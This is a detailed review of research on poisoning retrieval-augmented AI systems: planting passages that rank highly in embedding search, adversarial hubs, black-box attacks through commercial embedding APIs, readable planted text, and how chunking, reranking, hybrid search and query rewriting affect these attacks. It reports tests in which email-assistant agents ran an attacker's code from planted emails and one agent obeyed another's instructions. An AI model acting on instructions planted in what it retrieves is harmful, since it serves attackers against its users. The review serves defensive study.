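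Contriever was the most vulnerable retriever in the table and in Zhong and colleagues' tests. It was also by far the worst at ordinary search on MS MARCO, with an nDCG@10 of 0.21, while the other eight scored between 0.37 and 0.42. It was the only one of the nine not trained on MS MARCO, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are easier to attack on questions unlike those they were trained on. That can't be the whole explanation, because Contriever-MS was trained on MS MARCO and was nearly as easy to attack on a single subject.

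The main tests of copied questions in PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and AuthChain all used Contriever, so their success rates may not apply to other retrievers. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a copied question to an unrelated payload, the document reached Contriever's top ten for 96% of questions, but E5's for only 59% and MiniLM's for 33%. Copied questions can still work well on other retrievers, as Sung and colleagues found when they tested BGE-small on small collections. Operators who use another retriever should take the Contriever results as a warning that the attack is possible and measure its success rate on their own system.

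### Natural and planted hubs

A hub is a point in embedding space that is a near neighbour of unusually many other points. Hubs arise naturally in spaces with many dimensions, so a search system may repeatedly return the same irrelevant item even if no one has tampered with it. An attacker can create a hub deliberately by planting a document near the centroid of many questions.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed CorruptRAG, compared the two kinds in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. Their main tests used ImageBind, a model that places images, text and sound in one embedding space, so a caption can retrieve an image. They slightly altered an ordinary image to move its embedding towards the centroid of 100 random captions' embeddings. They then added the image to a gallery of 5,000 and searched with 25,000 captions.

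The altered image ranked first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub in the gallery. Because a single planted image takes only one place per search, correct images stayed in the top ten almost as often as before (79.8%, down from 81.0%), but they ranked first much less often (10.9%, down from 48.4%).

In ImageBind, captions had an average cosine of 0.219 with one another. For a large number of captions, the centroid formula predicts a best mean similarity of about √0.219, or 0.47, which is close to the 0.454 that Zhang and colleagues measured between the captions and their centroid. The altered images had an average cosine of 0.392 with the captions, compared with only 0.311 for the images the captions described. A planted image was therefore typically closer to a caption than the correct image was.

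Text collections are usually harder to attack this way. ImageBind's embeddings place images near other images and captions near other captions, so even a correct image is fairly far from its caption. When Zhang and colleagues used images to search for other images, the planted image ranked first for only 5.5% of searches, although it reached the top ten for 87.7% in a gallery of just 200. Pixels are also easier to adjust than words because their values can change by tiny amounts. The result for captions and images is therefore weak evidence of how often one planted text would rank first in a text collection.

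The same method can produce a hub for a single concept. Zhang and colleagues defined concepts in two ways, by a shared word and by k-means clusters of captions with similar embeddings. Hubs for a shared word ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing it, while hubs for a cluster ranked first for all the captions in it. The centroid formula would predict a difference in this direction, because captions in a cluster have similar embeddings, whereas captions that share a word may have little else in common.

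Search engineers already have methods for suppressing natural hubs, such as querybank normalisation, which records how similar each item is to a bank of typical queries. If an item often ranks highly for these queries, the system lowers its score in later searches. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this reduced the share of captions for which the general hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0%. But hubs built for a cluster still ranked first for 95.3% of their target captions, and hubs built for a shared word still did so for 22.9% of theirs.

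A simpler correction, which subtracts each item's average similarity to the bank, shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct image has a cosine of 0.3 with its caption and an average of 0 with the bank, so its corrected score is 0.3. A general hub with a cosine of 0.4 to every query drops to 0. A concept hub might have a cosine of 0.5 with queries about its concept but an average of only 0.05 with the bank, because few of the bank's queries concern that concept. Its corrected score of 0.45 still outranks the correct image. Zhang and colleagues also attribute their result to the targeted queries being different from the typical ones in the bank.

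Counting how often an item ranks first has a similar weakness. The hubs for a shared word ranked first for roughly 50 of the 25,000 captions (about 0.2%), compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub, so a search for unusually frequent results could easily miss them. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* that scanning one topic at a time found concept hubs that their scan of the whole collection had missed, though they were testing their own tool.

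## Do these attacks work on the models and products in use today?

Contriever, the retriever in most of the attacks so far, has about 110 million parameters. Developers now build the leading embedding models from text-generating language models with billions of parameters. Companies such as OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba also sell embeddings through an API. Customers send text and receive its embedding, but the company keeps the model's weights private.

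Making a few passages rank highly for many unseen questions is much harder on several of these newer models than on Contriever. Writing a passage for one known question still works on almost every model researchers have tried, including commercial ones. There is much less evidence about complete products, which usually do more than compare embeddings.

### Unseen questions on newer models

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (April 2026) repeated Zhong and colleagues' white-box attack on eight retrievers. It divided the training questions into 10 or 50 groups and planted one passage for each group. The table shows the share of unseen questions for which at least one of 50 planted passages ranked in the top 20, in collections of millions of texts.

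| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Six of the models, all but Contriever and BGE-M3, are built from text-generating language models. With only ten planted passages, the rate on those six never exceeded 16%, while on Contriever it ranged from 49% to 94%. The newer design still doesn't guarantee safety. Linq was almost immune on MS MARCO, but a planted passage reached the top 20 for more than 40% of HotpotQA questions, so testing Linq on MS MARCO alone would have badly underestimated the risk.

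A model that resists this attack can still have other weaknesses. ReasonIR resisted it very well, but in Fayyaz and colleagues' combined test it scored the foil above the document with the answer in 92% of pairs.

Larger models resisted the attack somewhat better in Qwen3-Embedding, the only family the analysis covered at several sizes. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded for 25.1% of questions with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11.0% with the 8-billion-parameter model. On Natural Questions, however, the 4-billion-parameter model resisted the attack slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

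The analysis also found some support for the idea that crowded embeddings help an attacker. On MS MARCO, the average cosine similarity between random documents had a correlation of 0.91 with the attack's success rate, but across only seven retrievers. The researchers left out Contriever because an attacker can also exploit the length of its vectors.

They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty for crowding. On a financial collection, the average cosine similarity between documents fell from 0.80 to 0.14 with no loss of ranking quality. The altered model performed no better overall on misspelt or reworded questions. The researchers don't report attacking it with planted passages, so the experiment doesn't test whether crowding causes the vulnerability.

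Nobody outside GTE's developers can say why it scored zero, because its training details aren't public. Unlike most models built from text-generating language models, it processes each token using the words both before and after it. Converting the small Qwen3 model to work the same way did not consistently make it more robust, although the researchers caution that their retraining may have been too brief.

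### How far to trust the low numbers

The April analysis describes its white-box results as a worst-case upper bound. This is reasonable in terms of access, since an attacker can't know more about a model than its weights, but the results also depend on how well the attacker searches for text. The analysis used only one search method, a refined version of the token-swapping method HotFlip.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods under the same limit on computation in *TROPT*, a software toolkit for optimising text against models. When the goal was to overcome chatbots' safety training, the basic version of HotFlip came last, well behind every other method. The ranking was much the same when they attacked four embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B (rank correlation 0.94).

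The refined HotFlip is stronger than the basic one, so this doesn't show how much the April figures would rise with a better method. But it is a reason not to treat a rate near zero as proof of safety. On E5, for example, ideal passages would have succeeded about five times as often as the ones GASLITE found.

The passages in the April analysis also had the advantage of carrying no payload, as did most of Zhong and colleagues' passages. A real attacker might lack that advantage.

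### Attacking a commercial model through its API

An attacker can measure similarity without a model's weights if the same embeddings are on sale. The attacker buys the embeddings of a question and a draft passage, computes their cosine similarity, changes the draft and tries again. This is a black-box attack, but the attacker still gets an exact similarity score for every draft.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested such an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Each planted passage contained malicious content followed by text optimised to bring the passage's embedding closer to the average embedding of 61 questions about Harry Potter. To optimise this text, the attacker replaced short runs of tokens at random and kept the changes that raised the similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten such passages to the roughly eight million in MS MARCO and searched with 62 other questions about Harry Potter.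 They also attacked the public model E5-base-v2, this time using its weights and the GASLITE method.

At least one planted passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the 62 test questions across the two models. Not having access to the models' weights therefore made little difference in this comparison. The rates also resemble the 70% average for E5 in the earlier GASLITE tests, which covered eight subjects. Ben-Tov and Sharif say they know of no earlier attack that did as well using only a proprietary model's embeddings.

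The test covered one commercial model, one subject and 62 questions, so it shows that the attack can work on such a model but not how often it typically does. The result is consistent with the low figures for newer models in the April analysis, because questions on one subject are easier to target than those in a general collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif included Qwen3-Embedding-8B in their comparison of search methods, which also used questions on single subjects, but they rank the methods without giving a success rate for that model.

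### One passage for one known question

An instruction planted in a large collection normally isn't retrieved, so the language model doesn't read it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind AuthChain), tested this with a payload that told the model to give a fixed answer to any question. On its own, the payload never reached the top five results in any of 11 BEIR collections.

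They then put a short sequence of optimised tokens in front of it. The attacker knew the question and could obtain embeddings from the model, but didn't have the model's weights and couldn't see the collection. The method scores batches of random token sequences and gradually favours the tokens that appear in the highest-scoring ones. It needed up to 150,000 embeddings per question, which cost about $0.21 at the prices of the OpenAI and Voyage models in the study.

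Chang and colleagues used gte-modernbert-base, an embedding model with 139 million parameters, and planted one text for each of 100 questions per collection. With five to ten added tokens, the planted text reached the top five results for almost every question in seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder to attack, but with about 15 tokens the planted text typically reached the top five for more than 80% of questions.

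The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured this match by the cosine similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine document, which a planted text has to exceed when k is 5. In NFCorpus, this similarity averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed. A company with several good documents on a subject is therefore harder to attack on that subject than one with a single vague memo, regardless of how many files either holds.

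Chang and colleagues say that copying the question into the planted text is much less effective than their method, but their evidence is mixed. In the main comparison, both methods had the same small number of tokens. Questions in ArguAna average 193 words, so 20 tokens can hold only a fragment of one, and a retrieval rate of around 20% for copied text isn't surprising. In later tests on a collection of emails, complete copies reached the top five results for every question in four out of five tasks.

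### Does the attacker need to know which model the system uses?

Chang and colleagues also attacked eight embedding models on FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial texts. The middle column below gives the share of questions for which the planted text reached the top five results when the attacker optimised it for the model in use. The last column gives the range when the attacker optimised it for one of the other seven models.

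| Embedding model | Optimised for this model | Optimised for another model |
|---|---|---|
| gte-modernbert-base | 100% | 40–60% |
| Contriever-MS | 100% | 20–40% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 100% | 90–100% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 70–90% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 100% | 70–100% |
| text-embedding-v4 (Alibaba) | 100% | 60–100% |
| voyage-3.5-lite (Voyage AI) | 100% | 30–60% |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 90% | 0–30% |

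Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each comes from only about ten questions. If so, an attack with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed on all ten questions in about one test out of 18. The results are good evidence that none of the eight models is safe from this attack, but not that the true rate is exactly 100%.

The success of attacks on Qwen3-Embedding-8B depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In the April analysis, 50 passages aimed at unseen questions reached the model's top 20 results for 0.3% to 11% of questions, even though the attacker had the model's weights. In Chang and colleagues' test, a single text aimed at one known question reached the top five every time, even though the attacker didn't have the weights.

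The two studies also seem to disagree about whether planted text works on a model it wasn't written for. In the April analysis, the researchers tried passages written for each of the eight retrievers on the other seven, and the success rate was below 1% for every pair in all three collections. In Chang and colleagues' test, text written for one model often worked on another.

The difference in goals probably explains much of this. Text written for a known question can include related words, which any competent encoder will match to it. There are no such obvious words for a passage aimed at the average of many questions, so its success may depend on quirks of one model. FiQA is also far smaller than the collections in the April analysis, though Chang and colleagues' results suggest that size alone matters little. Testing both kinds of text on the same models and collection would settle this,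 but nobody has done so.

The April result doesn't rule out more elaborate attacks on a hidden model. An attacker could train a copy of the model, optimise text against the copy, and plant that text in the real system. The researchers didn't test this because a poor copy would make a vulnerable model look safe.

OpenAI's model was the most resistant to text written for other models, and it was unusually sensitive to where the optimised tokens appeared. When Chang and colleagues scattered the tokens through the planted text, the success rate on OpenAI's model fell from 90% to 6%. The rate fell to 22% on Contriever-MS and stayed at 86% or higher on four of the other models. This sensitivity gives OpenAI's model limited protection, because text optimised for the end of the document still succeeded for 60% of questions.

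Small changes to the question's wording matter less. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the questions without changing the planted texts, the share of those texts reaching the top five results fell by less than 10% in most collections. The attacker still has to know what the user wants to ask.

### Can the planted text be readable?

Most of the optimised text in these tests is gibberish. The passages in the April analysis mix word fragments from several languages and scripts, so anyone who opened one would see at once that something was wrong. Software can also look for unnatural text, which gives attackers a reason to make it fluent.

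In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) had a language model propose each next token and kept the continuations that best combined similarity to a set of target questions with readability, as judged by a language model. The attacker needed embeddings from the retriever but not its weights, and each document took less than two minutes to write.

In the first experiment, the payload was an instruction for the language model to express love or hatred for something, such as a brand, whenever a question mentioned it. For each of ten keywords, Zhang and colleagues planted three documents in MS MARCO and tested 20 questions. For comparison, they used BEAST, a similar method that picks each word to be likely after the one before it but doesn't check whether the whole text is readable. GTE-Qwen in the table is GTE-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, which is built from a language model.

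| Planted text | Contriever, top 5 | Contriever, top 10 | GTE-Qwen, top 5 | GTE-Qwen, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable (adversarial decoding) | 46.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 41.0% |
| Unreadable (BEAST) | 53.0% | 67.0% | 24.0% | 41.0% |

Making the planted passages readable lowered the attack's success rate by about seven percentage points with Contriever and hardly at all with GTE-Qwen. Repeating the keyword wasn't enough on its own, since passages that GPT-4o filled with mentions of it reached Contriever's top ten for only 8% of questions.

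The standard for "readable" here is modest. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the texts from 0 to 5 and rejected those below 2, a score that 97% of ordinary MS MARCO documents reached. The check caught 81.8% of the BEAST texts and none of the readable ones. In a separate test, three students rated sample texts written to the method's target level of readability. Their ratings averaged 3.9, while GPT-4o's averaged 2.1. The texts might therefore satisfy a person skimming a page more easily than GPT-4o's ratings suggest, but nobody asked the students to look for planted documents.

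The second experiment started with 20 existing pieces of misinformation. Zhang and colleagues added a readable ending to each, optimised it for ten questions about the topic, and tested the resulting document on ten others. The share of test questions for which the document ranked in the top ten rose from 8.5% to 39.0% with Contriever, and from 18.0% to 48.5% with GTE-Qwen. The newer model, GTE-Qwen, was more vulnerable in this experiment. It belongs to the same family as the GTE model that scored zero in the April analysis, so a model's family doesn't reliably show how safe it is.

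The table understates how much effectiveness an attacker loses by keeping text readable, because BEAST is not the strongest method for producing unreadable text. A single GASLITE passage reached Contriever's top ten for 99.9% of unseen questions on one subject, compared with 60.8% for three readable documents here. The questions and payloads differ too much for an exact comparison. But Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods, including adversarial decoding and BEAST, and on chatbots these two did worse than most of the others. Some of that gap arises because both stop early, after using less than a tenth of the computation allowed.

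AuthChain's results showed that when an attacker targets one known question, making the planted text readable reduces its effectiveness very little. It is harder to write readable text that also ranks high for many questions the attacker hasn't seen.

For the attack to succeed, a readable document must also change the answer once the system retrieves it. In the keyword experiment, answers from three open language models with seven to nine billion parameters expressed the planted opinion in 66% to 89% of cases where a planted document was in the top five. Multiplying these rates by Contriever's 46% retrieval rate implies an overall success rate of roughly 30% to 41%.

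### Readable text without access to the target

An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a system uses can't compute exact retrieval scores. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attacker starts with a genuine document, such as a news article or medical guideline, and plants one altered version that contradicts a fact in it. The attacker doesn't know the system's retriever, language model, instructions or other documents.

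The attacker first has a language model imitate different kinds of users and write questions they might ask about the document. The attacker then works the content of these questions into the text without pasting them in as a block. Finally, the attacker revises the document repeatedly, using other retrievers and language models as stand-ins for the target, to improve both its rank and its persuasiveness. Because the resulting document is in ordinary language, the attack should depend less on the quirks of any one encoder.

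Chen and colleagues tested the attack on long documents about medicine, finance and world events, using three retrievers and three language models. They searched with each dataset's questions, which the attacker hadn't seen. They report that the attack was more successful and stealthier than earlier ones.

The attack is described as "query-agnostic", meaning that it requires no knowledge of users' questions. The attacker still chooses the source document and the fact to change, and the attack works only if users ask about that fact. This goal is much narrower than ranking highly for any question, but it is realistic, because someone who wants to change a system's answers about a drug's side effects already knows which subject to target.

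### From embedding models to products

An embedding model is only one part of a commercial product. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked commercial embedding models, as did Chang and colleagues, but both teams searched public collections with their own software. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their attack on hybrid retrieval or rerankers, and OpenAI's file search tool uses both. Their 90% success rate on an OpenAI embedding model therefore doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed against an OpenAI product.

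Evidence from products also needs care because planted text can reach a language model without ranking highly in an embedding search. A user may open a file or ask about the latest email. An assistant may save a planted instruction in its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. A web search engine may supply a page that it ranked by other signals, such as links. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier studies of planted instructions for relying on such shortcuts, for example by putting the malicious text in the latest email and having the user ask for that email.

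EchoLeak, an attack in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data without the user's involvement, has been cited as evidence that planted instructions are a practical threat, but not as an example of text optimised to rank highly. Castagnaro and colleagues' tests of Google's NotebookLM mainly examine whether altered documents survive text extraction, and don't measure how often such documents outrank genuine ones.

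Chang and colleagues' closest test to a complete product was an attack on an email assistant. They used a real mailbox from Enron, a defunct energy company whose emails are public, and had a language model write ten questions that the mailbox's owner might often ask. They planted one email for each question. The assistant ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini and could search the mailbox, send messages and, in some versions, run code.

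The assistant often rewrote the user's question before searching. The optimised emails still reached the top five in at least 98% of cases in every task. Emails that relied on a copy of the user's question did equally well in most tasks, but in one task they reached the top five in only 56% of cases with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o mini. The payload in that task was unrelated to the question, so the emails were only just similar enough to the original question to rank in the top five, and rewording it pushed many of them out.

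The assistant's response to a retrieved email varied far more. With the optimised emails, GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 2% to 4% of attempts when a single agent handled the whole job, and in 72% to 80% when several agents divided it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran code accepted another agent's instructions because it was given neither the original email nor the user's question.

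Both models date from 2024, so these percentages may not describe the assistants on sale now. The retrieval results depend less on the age of the language model, but they come from ten questions the attacker knew in advance and from a mailbox without keyword search or reranking.

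## Do chunking, keyword search and reranking keep planted documents out?

Most attack studies test a retriever on its own, with passages of a convenient length. A production system usually splits documents into chunks first. It may also combine embedding search with keyword search, rewrite the question or rerank the results. Operators add these stages to improve answers, but each one changes what a planted document needs to reach the language model. Chunking and reranking together can stop most attacks written for a retriever alone. They do much less against documents written with those stages in mind, and keyword search can favour documents that repeat the question's words.

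### Chunking and reranking together

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three earlier attacks on two kinds of system. One had only a retriever and a language model, and the other also split documents into chunks and reranked the candidates. Both used BGE-M3 embeddings. The table shows the range of attack success rates across six language models and three question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO).

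| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Attack adapted to both stages | 90–96% | 89–96% |

With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the full system answered 45% of questions correctly without an attack, 40% under PoisonedRAG and 14% under the adapted attack. The adapted attack plants documents whose parts each make sense alone, and the attacker tests them against a reranker as well as a retriever. The attacker doesn't need the target's own models, but had public models of the same type in the main tests.

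The table doesn't show which stage stopped the earlier attacks, because the second system added both at once. Other studies have tested the stages separately, and their results suggest that neither reliably blocks attacks.

### Does chunking separate the bait from the payload?

If chunking splits a planted document between the copied question and the false claim, the chunk that matches the user's question won't contain the claim, and the chunk that contains the claim may rank too low to be retrieved.

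Nie and colleagues measured how much similarity to the question a document keeps after this splitting by dividing its best chunk's similarity by the whole document's. With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the median ratio was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the three earlier attacks and 0.81 for the adapted one. Rerankers reliably kept a chunk only when the ratio was at least 0.70.

A document that fits in one chunk has a ratio of exactly 1, because its best chunk is the whole document. Zou and colleagues' planted texts should fit in a 512-character chunk, since a typical question and a 30-word payload take up about half of that. But the median ratio for PoisonedRAG at that chunk size was about 0.7, so at least half of the PoisonedRAG documents in this test must have been too long for one chunk. Shorter ones would have avoided the loss.

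Commercial systems also use much larger chunks. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists default or recommended sizes of 500 to 1,024 tokens for two Google products, Microsoft's Azure AI Search and the LlamaIndex software library. A 512-token chunk holds nearly 400 English words, enough for several PoisonedRAG texts.

Chunking seems to make little difference at the sizes tested. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* tested its own attack on Wikipedia using 512-token chunks that overlapped by 128 tokens. Compared with indexing whole documents, chunking raised the attack's retrieval rate by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points and left its overall success almost unchanged. The overlap can keep a claim and its supporting text together near a chunk boundary, and splitting a long planted document produces several candidates for retrieval instead of one.

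Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, which tested 432 combinations of settings. The choice between 512-token and 768-token chunks was not among the five strongest influences on any of the study's three retrieval measures. Retrieving five passages instead of two mattered more, raising the share of questions with a planted document among the results by about nine percentage points.

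Small chunks don't stop attacks that use short planted texts. In *Confundo* (2026), an attack with planted texts of about 31 words succeeded for 88% of questions in a system with chunks of 128 tokens. Its success rate fell slightly as the chunks grew, because a larger chunk surrounded the planted text with more unrelated material. Some longer attacks did better with larger chunks, so no single chunk size weakens every attack.

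How a system embeds its chunks also has some effect. Late chunking runs the whole document through the encoder before dividing it, so each chunk's embedding reflects the surrounding text as well. With 128-character chunks, Nie and colleagues' adapted attack succeeded 70–77% of the time under late chunking, compared with 80–86% when the system embedded each chunk separately. The reduction is modest, and most products use much larger chunks.

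### Does a reranker notice that a passage doesn't answer the question?

A reranker can in principle detect that a passage shares the question's words without answering it, and Nie and colleagues' results suggest that this can make attacks much less successful. Their full adapted attack succeeded 92% of the time with GPT-4o on Natural Questions. The success rate fell to 56% when they left out only the part of the method aimed at the reranker, and to 14% when they optimised the planted documents for the retriever alone.

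How much each part contributes is uncertain because the preprint's text and table don't match. Nie and colleagues write that removing the reranker part caused the largest drop, but their table shows a larger drop, to 43%, from removing the part that keeps each chunk coherent. The text also gives smaller losses than the table for two of the parts.

Rerankers can also favour passages that contain a copied question. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted a question at the start of random MS MARCO passages and recorded how often the altered passages ranked in the top five.

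| Type of model | Question inserted once | Question inserted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Five embedding models | 0–18% | 34–47% |
| Four rerankers | 9–37% | 43–61% |

The comparison shows that a reranker may promote a passage about something else entirely because the passage contains the question. It doesn't prove that rerankers are more vulnerable than embedding models, because the attacker had an easier task against the rerankers. Each altered passage competed with 100 candidates from a BM25 search, whereas the embedding models ranked it against the whole collection.

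In a small test, *From Association to Causation* (2026) also found that a reranker failed to demote documents stuffed with keywords. Across eight topics, reranking improved the average rank of the document with the answer from 2.88 to 2.63, but the two stuffed documents on each topic still ranked higher, at 2.06 on average.

In *Confundo*, adding a reranker reduced the attack's success from 88% to 78%. AuthChain succeeded for 54% of questions without the reranker and 55% with it. Both attacks produce fluent text that directly states an answer, so a reranker is unlikely to reject it. *Confundo* also attributes the small effect to the language model, whose answers changed little with the order of the passages.

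A reranker can exclude a planted text only if it receives more candidates than it passes on. If a system retrieves three chunks, reorders them and gives all three to the language model, any planted chunk among them still reaches the model. If the system reranks 50 candidates and keeps three, the reranker can remove a planted chunk, but planted chunks that the first search ranked as low as 50th can also reach the model.

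General-purpose language models seem better than specialised rerankers at spotting copied questions. When Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o to score passages for relevance from 0 to 3, it never gave a 2 or 3 to a random passage with a copied question. In *E-GEO* (2025), a study of product search, five language models used as rerankers moved keyword-stuffed product texts down by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 places. However, two of the five, DeepSeek and Llama, moved products up when their texts used some other manipulations, including hidden text.

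GPT-4o did much worse when the passage was relevant but contained something that didn't belong. After Tamber and Lin added a random sentence to the start of relevant passages, GPT-4o still gave 98% of them a score of 2 or 3. A planted document that discusses the right subject but contains one false claim poses a similar problem. A relevance score measures whether a passage addresses the question, so even an accurate judge may give such a document the top score.

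### What does keyword search add?

A planted text optimised only for embedding similarity may contain few of the question's words. Hybrid retrieval also scores documents by keyword, which puts such a text at a disadvantage. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested this with attacks that each planted two documents. One set up the other, which carried the payload, and both had to reach the top five results.

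Thornton combined the two scores as

$$\text{score} = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)b$$

where v is the embedding similarity and b the BM25 score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for every question. The weight α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A planted document also had to appear for fewer than 30% of ordinary questions to count as stealthy, since a document that turns up everywhere is easier to notice.

| Attack and search method | Documents in collection | Both retrieved | Both retrieved and stealthy |
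|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for embeddings, embedding search | 67,941 | 19 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Optimised for embeddings, hybrid search | 67,941 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Optimised for embeddings and keywords, hybrid search | 2,000 | 25 of 25 | 5 to 11 of 25 |

Hybrid search blocked all 50 attacks at every weight. This is a strong result for these attacks, but attacks with a true success rate of 5% would still fail all 50 times in about one test in 13.

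Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks much harder when the attacker also targets keywords, citing a fall in success from 38% to 20–44%, but these figures measure different things. The 38% is the share of attacks that got both documents retrieved, while the 20–44% is the share that did so and also met a stealth requirement. Between embedding search and hybrid search, success rose from 38% to 100% on the first measure and from 6% to 20–44% on the stricter one. These increases don't show that hybrid retrieval made the system more vulnerable either, because the planted documents in the hybrid tests had far fewer documents to compete with.

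In a second collection, a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both planted documents reached the top five results in all 25 attacks, whether the system used hybrid search or dropped the keyword search. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for most ordinary questions. An operator might therefore notice them sooner, but they would affect more users until then.

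The scoring formula shows why the successful result doesn't extend to documents that repeat the question. Suppose a genuine document scores 0.8 on embeddings and 0.7 on keywords, while a planted document scores 1 on embeddings and 0 on keywords. With α at 0.7, the genuine document gets 0.77 and the planted one 0.70, so the planted one ranks lower even though keywords count for only 30% of the score. A short text that repeats the question can score close to 1 on both, which puts its total close to 1 whatever the weight.

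Sung and colleagues planted copied questions, which still reached the top ten for at least 91% of questions under hybrid retrieval. *Confundo* reports nearly perfect retrieval of its planted texts with both BM25 and an open-source hybrid search engine. Pereira and colleagues planted documents that opened with the question and a false claim, and found that the share of questions with a planted document among the results was about four percentage points higher with BM25 than with a dense retriever.

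One of Thornton's results seems to conflict with this. Adding keywords to two embedding-optimised documents, in amounts from 1% to 15% of their length, did not get both into the top five in any of 25 settings. But those attacks used documents of 300 to 350 tokens and needed both to rank that high. Sung and colleagues needed only one document in the top ten, and theirs repeated the whole question.

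Hybrid retrieval therefore helps keep out text that matches only in embedding space, including much of the gibberish that optimisation produces. It offers little protection against query anchoring, which needs no optimisation or technical skill. Thornton didn't measure how the hybrid weights affected ordinary search quality.

### Does rewriting the question help?

When a system rewrites the question before searching, a planted document has to match words the attacker may not have anticipated. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting weakens retrievers' preferences for short documents, early answers, literal matches and repetition in *Masking or Mitigating?*, using six retrievers and Fayyaz and colleagues' document pairs.

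The simplest method has a language model rephrase the question. HyDE has the model write a passage that might answer the question, then searches with that passage instead of the question. Query2Doc adds such a passage to the original question. The table gives the average size of the t-statistic across the four biases, where a smaller value means a less consistent bias. For the test that combines all the biases, the last three columns show how often a retriever preferred the document with the answer.

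| Search text | Average t | RetroMAE | Contriever | COCO-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.7 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Rephrased question | 4.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 7.0 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.2 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |

Rephrasing cut the average t-statistic by 54% but made almost no difference when the biases acted together. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rephrasing makes the scores noisier, which increases the standard error and shrinks t even if the retriever still responds to the same surface properties.

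To check, they measured how strongly retrieval scores correlated with each property. After rephrasing, the correlation with repeated question words roughly doubled, and the correlation with the answer's position rose even more. HyDE and Query2Doc more genuinely weakened the preferences for brevity and literal matches, but every method made retrievers more sensitive to repetition. The generated passages often repeated the question's terms, which could help a planted document that does the same.

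The best result in the combined test was 26%, with HyDE and COCO-DR, after the researchers further trained the language model on the article behind each document pair. A real system wouldn't know in advance which article held the answer. Even with that advantage, the retriever chose correctly far less often than it would have by guessing.

These tests compare pairs of documents and don't include attacks, but studies of reworded questions give some idea of the effect. In Zou and colleagues' tests, rewording the questions made PoisonedRAG only slightly less effective, but *Confundo* reports a 40–50% drop in effectiveness for PoisonedRAG and three other earlier attacks. The attack in *Confundo*, which allows for different phrasings, became only 7% less effective.

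The comparison may be unfair to PoisonedRAG. *Confundo*'s example of a PoisonedRAG text lacks the copied question that Zou and colleagues put before the payload. *Confundo* also planted one text per question instead of five. Query rewriting can disrupt a text written for one wording, but an attacker who expects rewriting can prepare for several wordings.

### Systems that search more than once

Some newer systems, often called agents, search repeatedly before answering, using the results of each search to decide what to look for next. They can ignore a weak document and find better evidence in a later search, but a planted document can also influence what they search for next.

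In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both effects on two agent designs, each with two language models. PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's response for at most 10% of questions. An attack designed to redirect later searches succeeded for 23% to 78% of questions, although the attacker could only publish documents and observe the searches the agent displayed.

The 10% figure isn't directly comparable with PoisonedRAG's earlier success rates, because the attacker here wanted a harmful response rather than a plausible wrong answer. PoisonedRAG also lowered accuracy, which its success rate doesn't measure. With Llama 3.3 and one of the agent designs, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 75% to 56% under PoisonedRAG and to 20% under the attack that redirected later searches.

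## What evidence does an analyst lose?

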